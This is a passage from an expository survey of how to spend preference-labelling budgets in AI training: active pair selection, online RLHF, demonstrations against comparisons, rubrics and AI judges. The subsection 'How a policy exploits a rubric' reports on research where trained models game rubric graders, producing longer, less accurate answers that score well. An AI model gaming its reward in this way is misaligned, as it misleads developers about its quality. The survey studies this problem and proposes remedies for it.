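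For DPO, choosing pairs by uncertainty or by searching for the best answer did worse than choosing them at random. DTS often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, which choose pairs with a large expected difference in quality. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The paper bases its headline claim, that one-sixth of the labels can be enough, on this result.

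At $1.30 each, 10,000 labels instead of 60,000 would save $65,000. But DeltaQwen did slightly better still with no labels, by always treating the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Most of DPO's gain from large-gap pairs may therefore have come from pairing good answers with bad ones, rather than from the judge's verdicts. DeltaQwen was much worse than random choice for training a reward model, which has to learn finer distinctions.

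The saving was also much smaller for reward models. With active selection, a reward model needed about 40,000 labels to match one trained on the full dataset without it, a saving of about a third. Developers who train a reward model should expect selection alone to save closer to a third of the labels.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

Asghari and colleagues tested collection and selection together, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They compared four methods, collecting labels in batches of 64 for each.

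| Method | Who wrote the answers that the rater compared | When the models learned from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after the last label |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Every 25,600 labels, with fresh training on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels, by small updates |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with an ensemble choosing the pair | Every 64 labels, by small updates |

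Periodic collection is the batched method that Ziegler and colleagues recommended. Shorter rounds improve the results but require more computation, because each round retrains both models from their starting points. The online methods avoid this retraining by updating the existing models.

All four methods use a version of REINFORCE. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, the online methods change the policy in the direction

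(P − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that y beats y′, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. Suppose P is 0.7 for the better answer. Without the nudge, the two answers have weights of 0.2 and −0.2. If ε were 0.01, the weights would be 0.21 and −0.19.

Without this small change, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of the collapse, but both gave a weaker policy.

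The reason may be how the method picks its training answers. If answers were sampled directly from the policy, adding a constant to every reward would make no difference on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. But the method samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, and it trains partly on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. On those answers, the constant slightly pushes probabilities up overall. This may counteract the tendency, seen in DPO, for both answers in a pair to become less likely.

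A KL penalty also keeps each update small by holding the policy close to a running average of its recent versions rather than to the starting policy. The policy can therefore change a lot over the whole run, provided it changes slowly enough for new labels to keep the reward model accurate.

#### How the ensemble chooses a pair

The information-directed method has 100 versions of the reward model, which share one large network. Each version adds two small networks of its own to the main estimate, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The learned network can correct for the random one on familiar answers, so the 100 versions give similar estimates, but on unfamiliar answers the random differences remain. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters, so the method takes far less computation than training 100 separate reward models.

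For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. People are asked to compare the pair for which the 100 predictions of P vary most. In the sentiment example, they would be asked about "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

The policy trains on the pair that the rater saw and also on the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. The rater therefore judges a pair that is informative for the reward model, while the policy gets pairs with a large gap in quality. This may explain why selection by uncertainty worked here but failed when Melikidze and colleagues fed the same pairs directly to DPO.

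#### What the experiment measured

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched offline training on 200,000. The periodic method would not yet have finished its first round by then, so at that budget periodic collection is the same as offline collection.

Selection explains only part of the tenfold saving, since the online method without the ensemble also did much better than offline training. Fresh answers helped even without a reward model. The best version that updated the policy directly did somewhat better than offline training, though much worse than the online method with a reward model.

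The labels in these runs came from a reward model, not from people. The reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Its choices were therefore noisy, and it was much larger than the models trained to imitate it, which made the test harder.

But the simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and its standards never drifted. Real raters also disagree with one another because their tastes differ. The same simulator judged the final policies, so a policy could have raised its win rate by exploiting the simulator's quirks.

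Real raters would also have to keep pace with training. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take 313 batches. If a comparison takes five minutes, a team of 40 needs ten minutes per batch, or about 52 hours in total, plus the time for updates. That is practical, but it leaves almost no time to check a batch before the models train on it. This problem was one of Ziegler and colleagues' main reasons for giving up online collection.

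### Could the saving reach a thousandfold?

Asghari and colleagues predict that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between methods, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If the efficient method has exponent b₁ and the offline method b₂, the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). For the saving to rise from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70, and if the exponents were equal, it would stay at 10.

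The offline curve also has to hold at 1 billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiment, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the answer.

The fitted curves don't match the law proposed by Aouad and colleagues, in which the gain in reward grows with the square root of log M. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of losing to the starting policy shrinks roughly as e^(−R) once the reward gain R is large. In the fitted curves, that chance shrinks as n^(−b), so R must grow in proportion to log n, which is faster than the square root of log n. The two shapes are similar over the range that experiments have covered, but they diverge at larger numbers.

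Suppose instead that both methods followed the square-root law, and that the efficient method's gain was always the same multiple of the offline method's. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels would then grow to only about 23-fold at a million labels if every judgement were relevant to every prompt, or about 45-fold if one judgement in a hundred were relevant to any given prompt.

However, the law may not apply to both methods. It assumes that people compare pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, which is true of offline collection but not of a system that keeps improving its answers and choosing its questions. If the law applied only to the offline method, that method's progress would slow more than the fitted curve predicts, and the saving could exceed a thousandfold. The law is therefore consistent with the prediction but doesn't support the specific figure.

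The thousandfold figure also compares the method with buying a billion labels, which nobody would do because they would cost $1.3 billion at $1.30 each. A developer with 20,000 well-chosen labels, worth $26,000, needs to know how much the model would improve with a million, which would cost $1.3 million. The fitted curve and the square-root law both predict further improvement, but the law predicts less.

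## How is an hour of human judgement best spent?

Besides comparing answers, a person can write an example answer (a demonstration), rate an answer, rank several, or write criteria for a machine to apply. When an output takes minutes to judge, it is usually best to collect some demonstrations and then a larger number of comparisons, with one person judging each pair. When an output takes an expert hours to judge, the expert can often achieve more by writing criteria.

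### How long each kind of label takes

OpenAI researchers training models to summarise novels estimated that labellers needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). If a labeller reads a passage and makes only one comparison, reading takes more than half the time, so the researchers usually asked for three comparisons per passage, one for each pair among three summaries.

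| Work on one passage | Total time | Labels | Time per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 6.5 minutes | 1 demonstration | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries | 4 minutes | 1 comparison | 4 minutes |
| Compare three summaries in pairs | 5.4 minutes | 3 comparisons | 1.8 minutes |

The last row uses the time the researchers measured. Their separate estimates for reading and comparing add up to 7 minutes, but labellers had to take in each summary only once.

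The three comparisons overlap, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C. Three summaries have six possible orders, so ranking them gives at most log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information, while three unrelated comparisons could give 3. Ranking is still the better use of an hour here, because a labeller can either rank three summaries for each of 11 passages, for up to 29 bits, or compare one pair for each of 15 passages, for up to 15 bits.

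The saving from reusing a prompt depends on how long the prompt takes to read. Reusing a single-line prompt saves little, and Hou and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest that adding prompts helps more than adding answers to the same ones.

Labellers who have read outputs to compare them can also rate them without rereading. Wu and colleagues' labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and a reward model trained to predict the ratings was about as accurate as one trained on the comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues had similar success with ratings of translations, but Ziegler and colleagues' labellers couldn't use a numerical scale consistently. A developer can collect both ratings and comparisons for the first few hundred outputs and see which predicts new judgements better.

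### Demonstrations or comparisons?

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration may contain thousands. A demonstration can also show the model a kind of answer the model would never have produced. But much of the information in a demonstration concerns incidental wording, and a model that only imitates cannot learn which of its own answers are better.

Wu and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons on single passages. They trained three 6-billion-parameter models to imitate roughly 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then collected roughly 5,000 comparisons for the first model and 10,000 for the second, and used them to give each a round of reinforcement learning with a reward model.

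A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat one trained to imitate 20,000 demonstrations. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the 10,000 of each took about 1,380 hours of human work, 36% less than the roughly 2,170 hours for the 20,000 demonstrations.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, looked more closely at how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons, which they used for DPO. In over 1,000 training runs, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from none to all. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

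Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, it helped to make a growing share of them comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The original model often gave an answer with no working. DPO discourages large departures from the original model, and even 10,000 comparisons did not reliably teach the model to set out its reasoning in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on mathematics by 15–20%.

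These budgets are measured in examples rather than hours. If a demonstration takes 3.6 times as long as a comparison, as in Wu and colleagues' project, the case for comparisons is stronger. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and still favoured collecting some demonstrations first and then comparisons, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

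The threshold of 1,000 examples may not apply elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics data, and Wu and colleagues' comparisons became clearly better value only after 10,000 or more demonstrations. DPO also tends to get less from comparisons than a reward model does, so the study may understate how useful comparisons are.

### Three people on one pair, or one person on each of three?

Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability q = 0.7, and raters make mistakes independently. A majority of three is right with probability

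q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

This improves accuracy from 70% to 78%, for three times the price. The same money could instead buy one label for each of three pairs. If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability q gives 1 − H(q) bits of information about which is better, where H is the binary entropy.

| Use of three labels | Information about which answers are better |
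|---|---|
| One label on each of three pairs | 0.36 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping every vote | 0.31 bits |
| Three labels on one pair, keeping only the majority | 0.25 bits |

Labelling new pairs is better than collecting second opinions on old ones whenever labellers' accuracy is between chance and perfect, because a second opinion on the same pair partly repeats the first. New pairs also expose the reward model to more kinds of answer. If a developer collects several votes on a pair, it should train on all of them, since a unanimous verdict is more reliable than a split one.

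When outputs are expensive, collecting three votes on one pair can be better than labelling three new pairs, because it requires two outputs instead of six. If each label is 70% accurate, the majority of three votes gives more information per dollar when producing a pair costs more than about 85% as much as a label. Two chatbot answers cost far less than that, but two attempts at an hour-long coding task could cost more.

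Asking a third person only if the first two disagree gives the same majority verdict with an average of 2.42 labels instead of three, and lowers the threshold to about 31%. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, describes a similar procedure for 3,695 human verdicts, with a third expert settling disagreements. Repeated labels make sense there because the verdicts were used to check AI graders. Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy of everything tested on it, whereas a reward model can average out wrong labels in a large training set.

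Real raters also make many of the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of an average of 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters with the same accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled most of the people who checked them, and asking more people doesn't help with those.

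### Dividing a long task into parts

Wu and colleagues' labellers took over 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to summarise it. The human time that produced about 100,000 labels for the project would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. The researchers avoided this cost by dividing the work:

1. Software cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
2. The model summarises groups of these summaries, then summarises the results, until one summary covers the whole book.
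3. Labellers judge each summary only against the text it was made from, which is either a passage or a set of shorter summaries.

Nobody has to read the whole book, and each task takes less than a fiftieth of the time. The labels also generalised well. Training only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them worked about as well as training on every level of summary.

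The final summaries were plausible but much worse than human ones on average. Just over 5% of those from the best model scored 6 out of 7. Some errors came from dividing the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller with the same passage could easily miss the mistake. Errors also built up from level to level, and labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

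Dividing a task works best when people can judge each part without knowing the rest. It works much less well for a mystery novel, where an early detail may not matter until the end.

### Writing criteria once and using them many times

*Exposía* (2026), a dataset of students' academic writing, reports that grading one short research proposal took one to two hours. If training needs thousands of such scores, experts can't supply them one at a time.

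They can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt, usually with a weight for each. A language model then checks every answer against the list. If w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. A doctor might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking when the pain began and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that advises emergency care and avoids jargon earns 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75.

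HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this approach to 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or about ten per conversation (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*).

The expert's time is a fixed cost for each prompt. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write rubrics for notes produced by an AI medical scribe. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The researchers then used each rubric to score 70 notes, so the clinician's time cost 42 cents per note. The company that makes the scribe funded the study.

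Difficult professional tasks take much longer. Experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task in *ProfBench* (2025), which included writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria and judging three answers. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. If a rubric takes 15 hours to write and grading one answer by hand takes 1.5 hours, the rubric starts to save expert time with the eleventh answer. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt reaches that point the first time it uses the prompt.

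Automated grading costs much less than human grading. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on grading for 50 training steps. Each step had 32 prompts with eight answers each, so the $12 covered 12,800 scores at about a tenth of a cent each. The same number of human scores at $1.30 each would have cost $16,640. Long outputs cost more to grade, with an average of 27 cents per research report in *DRBench Pro*.

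Each prompt needs its own rubric, whereas a reward model can score answers to new prompts. A thousand rubrics would cost $29,500 at the clinicians' average, but $1.5 million if each took 15 hours at the same hourly rate. Rubrics are therefore most attractive when a modest number of prompts is enough. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with expert rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. Its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data.

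### Do expert criteria make a better reward?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using expert knowledge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Except in the first row of the table, training used GRPO with an AI grader.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
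| Expert answers, which the model imitated | 20.4% |
| A grader's rating from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A grader's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers were least useful as demonstrations, and reference answers helped most as a source of grading criteria. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and let a model turn it into a rubric. But HealthBench grades with rubrics written by physicians, so it favours models trained on rubrics.

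In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges were less accurate with criteria they wrote themselves, without an expert's answer, than with human criteria. The researchers gave seven judges 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer looked more impressive. The judges picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with their own criteria, and 73% to 85% of the time with human criteria. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 75.4% of the time with only two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

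One test prompt asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into another format, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. Even with human criteria, judges sometimes noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway.

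Experts also have to word criteria so that the grader applies them as intended. Mehta and colleagues had a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as a violation. They therefore test each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the grader's verdict changes too.

### How a policy exploits a rubric

A rubric is still an imperfect reward, and models learn to exploit its weaknesses during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had three stronger models check the grader's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria newly marked as met early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and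 21%. The graders typically erred by accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them in their main tests, so some of the improvement may come from errors GPT-4o-mini made in both roles.

A better grader can't fix what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Those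 rubrics came from an automated system, but HealthBench's physicians also gave 76% of the weight in theirs to such criteria.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy has no fixed list to exploit, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the current answers, which raised scores by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. None of these methods can supply a requirement that nobody thought of, so experts still need to read some of the trained model's answers without looking at the rubric, then add any missing criteria to it.

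### Critiques that help people check

A language model can also help the person judging. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. Labellers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws, and were also 50% more likely to find a flaw planted in a deliberately misleading summary.

Help from a model can also save time. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people labelled videos 23% faster when they started from a model's suggested labels. But they may accept the suggestions without checking them. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. A reward model trained on their labels would learn those errors as if they were human preferences.

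How much an AI assistant helps human judges depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues let an AI fact-checker decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the 280 sentences it was least sure about. On these, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When people saw the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped more, raising the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%.

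As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who uses an assistant should keep giving some raters the same questions without it, and withdraw it once those raters are as accurate as the assisted ones.

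## When can an AI judge replace the human one?

An AI judge can do most of the labelling when it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another and its mistakes are hard for the policy to exploit. Human labels cost roughly 10 to 130 times as much as AI labels, so a developer with a small budget will usually do better with AI labels. Developers still need some human labels to check the judge and assess the finished policy.

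### How an AI judge labels a pair

Anthropic researchers introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 as part of a method called Constitutional AI. People compared answers for helpfulness, and a language model compared them for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then tested the two kinds of feedback against each other. Their best procedure for labelling summaries had three steps:

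1. The judge reads a description of a good summary, the original text and two candidate summaries, and writes a short explanation of which is better.
2. A program adds the explanation to the prompt and records how probable the judge makes "1" and "2" as the next token.
3. The program repeats both steps with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results.

If the judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 70%. The reward model trains on this percentage, which reflects the judge's confidence, as DP3O's softened labels do.

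Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same dataset. They then used each to train a policy, and people judged the results.

| Task | Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
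| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people had no clear preference between the policy trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels, on either summaries or helpfulness. Yet the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74% against 79%). A judge's agreement with people is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of the policy trained with its labels.

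The judge's size affected how often it agreed with people. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with them on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 63%. Both figures are higher than they would be across all pairs, because the researchers used only those on which the human labeller had been confident.

### How large is the price gap?

| Study | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
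| Lee and colleagues, summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.010 | 127 |

The second row comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), in which paid workers and GPT-5.2 labelled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. This is easier than comparing two long answers, so the price of human labels is low.

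Banerjee and colleagues' figures include the cost of generating the prompts and answers with a model, but judging accounted for about 99% of the total. Their judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, labelled each pair by the majority of 32 votes.

Most of those votes were probably unnecessary. If the errors in K votes have a correlation of ρ with one another, the votes are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

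independent ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges on a set of deliberately difficult pairs. At 0.95, 32 votes are worth only 1.05 independent ones. Five votes by the smallest Qwen3 judge were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Lee and colleagues even found that averaging 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with people. With two votes per pair, one in each order, Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per pair.

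At such prices, a developer can have the judge score every rollout. One vote on a helpfulness pair cost about $0.0003. At that price, 2 million scores would cost about $620, compared with $2.6 million for people. Lee and colleagues had a small PaLM 2 model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. Direct scoring also avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes.

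### The same money for people or for models

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal cost. They trained the base models Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. The human data came from existing datasets, which they priced at $1.30 per sample. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model played a user with a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two answers for the Qwen3 judge to compare.

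Each policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the pairs with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, a third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each policy's answers with reference answers.

| Budget | Human samples | AI samples, helpfulness | AI samples, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

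Most of the improvement in helpfulness from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then it levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% at a lower spend to 79.4% at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra samples added little new information because one small model wrote all the answers and one judge labelled them.

Policies trained on the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, hardly improved with budgets of up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen did better than they did with any tested amount of AI data, but Olmo did not. The researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched AI data at a budget well below $13,000.

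On summaries, even with $13,000 of human data, all three models did worse than they did with AI data. AI data produced most of its gain within the first $100. Llama's win rate reached 72% with AI data and 59% with human data. These patterns held at assumed prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human sample. The price would have to fall much further to change the result. If it took 10,000 human samples to match $400 of AI data, each could cost at most 4 cents.

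The source of the human data also made a large difference. HelpSteer3's annotators compared assistant answers using written guidelines, whereas the SHP dataset treats a Reddit comment as better than another if it scored higher despite appearing later. Every model did worse after training on SHP than with no training, probably because Reddit scores also depend on humour and visibility.

### Were the labels better, or the answers?

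The AI data's advantage may have come partly from the answers rather than the labels. An assistant model wrote the answers, and the policies began by imitating the ones the judge preferred, so the policies could have improved even if the judge had chosen at random. The human summarisation data compared summaries from 2020, many of them written by much weaker models, so even a good judge could only pick the better of two dated summaries.

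Lee and colleagues' experiment compares human and AI judges more cleanly, because both labelled the same dataset. Human and AI labels did about equally well on summaries and helpfulness. Much of the AI labels' advantage in Banerjee and colleagues' study therefore probably came from their lower price and from better answers, rather than from better judgement.

The win rates also depend on the AI judge that measured them, gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers rated 50 pairs per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, slightly less than they agreed with each other (80%). On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, more than they agreed with each other (60%). With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

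For summaries, the judge's instructions put brevity and correct format ahead of coverage. Policies trained on AI data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. Some of the gap between them may therefore reflect the instructions rather than readers' preferences.

The study also used only DPO, which usually gets less out of a set of comparisons than a reward model does. A better method might help human data more, since there was little of it at most budgets. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and using a stronger model to write the answers could raise the level at which AI data stops helping.

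### Why mixing can fail and routing can work

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between human and AI feedback, giving people 95% to 99% of the money. The mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of the time, less than with either source alone. AI samples are so cheap that even when people received 95% of the money, the helpfulness data had about 9,500 human samples and 64,000 AI ones. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from training a reward model on both kinds of label together.

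*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for choosing which pairs of responses people should label and which GPT-4 should label. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs. They trained reward models on many combinations of these labels and fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled. They then used the formula to choose which pairs to send to people. With about 37% human labels, the reward model scored higher than one trained on human labels alone. Human labels helped most for requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

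These findings are compatible because the two studies mixed labels differently. Banerjee and colleagues pooled two separate datasets without regard to where the judge was weak. The Ai2 method gives each pair one label, from whichever source seems more useful for that kind of pair.

Suppose that 37% of pairs are hard, that people are right on 80% of all pairs, and that the AI judge is right on 90% of the easy pairs but only 55% of the hard ones.

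| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| AI judge only | 77% |
| People, for a random 37% | 78% |
| People only | 80% |
| People, for the hard 37% | 86% |

Routing each pair to either the AI or a human can produce more correct labels than either source alone, which mixing their labels at random cannot do. For 10,000 pairs at $1.30 per human label, routing would also cut the cost of human labels from $13,000 to $4,810. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system applied the same principle by leaving confident verdicts to the AI.

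The evidence for routing is limited. Its gains were measured on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that higher RewardBench scores often fail to carry over to other tests. The formula also needs pairs that both people and a model have labelled, so the first project to use it saves nothing, and later projects save only if the same kinds of pairs remain hard.

### Using human labels as a correction

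A developer can also use human labels to measure the judge's bias. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, while people pick it 55% of the time. Adding 1,000 human labels to 99,000 AI labels only lowers the overall rate to 69.85%. If the judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people judged, the developer can estimate the 15-point gap and subtract it from the judge's rate. If the judge's labels differ from the human labels on 30% of pairs, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.7 points.

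Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels) on the pairs people judged

They also reweight the human-labelled pairs if the answers in those pairs came from a different model. In a summarisation test with 20% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate from 71.8% to 74.6%, compared with 81.6% when every label was trusted. It helped even when only 5% of the labels were trusted. But the researchers had built a preference for long summaries into the judge, and they used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human labellers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove a known bias, but not how much it would help with real people.

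*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators. The corrected method did better than ordinary DPO at every number of human comparisons tested, from 100 to 1,250 out of 5,000.

### What developers say about their own mix

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) combines two kinds of preference pair, neither of which needs a person to compare the answers. In one, a GPT model judges answers from a pool of other models. In the other, a large model's answer is automatically preferred to a small model's, as in the DeltaQwen rule. The two kinds improved different skills, and using both worked best. Replacing the models that wrote the answers with stronger ones brought no improvement at first, probably because the two answers in each pair then differed too little in quality.

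Skywork AI relies more on people. In the first stage of its pipeline, annotators verified a set of comparisons over eight rounds. For each new comparison, the system found similar ones that people had already labelled and showed them to the AI judges as examples. In the second stage, AI judges and reward models processed millions more comparisons without further human work.

In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised their contribution by 0.9 points. The gain from human annotators also depended on how they worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those with detailed guidelines, a search engine and AI tools added 3.2.

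### Errors that AI labels pass on

An AI judge's preference for answers in a particular position is the easiest bias to deal with. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, their smallest judge chose the same position again in 56% of cases, and their largest in 18%. Newer judges still have this bias. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results largely cancels the bias, but doubles the price.

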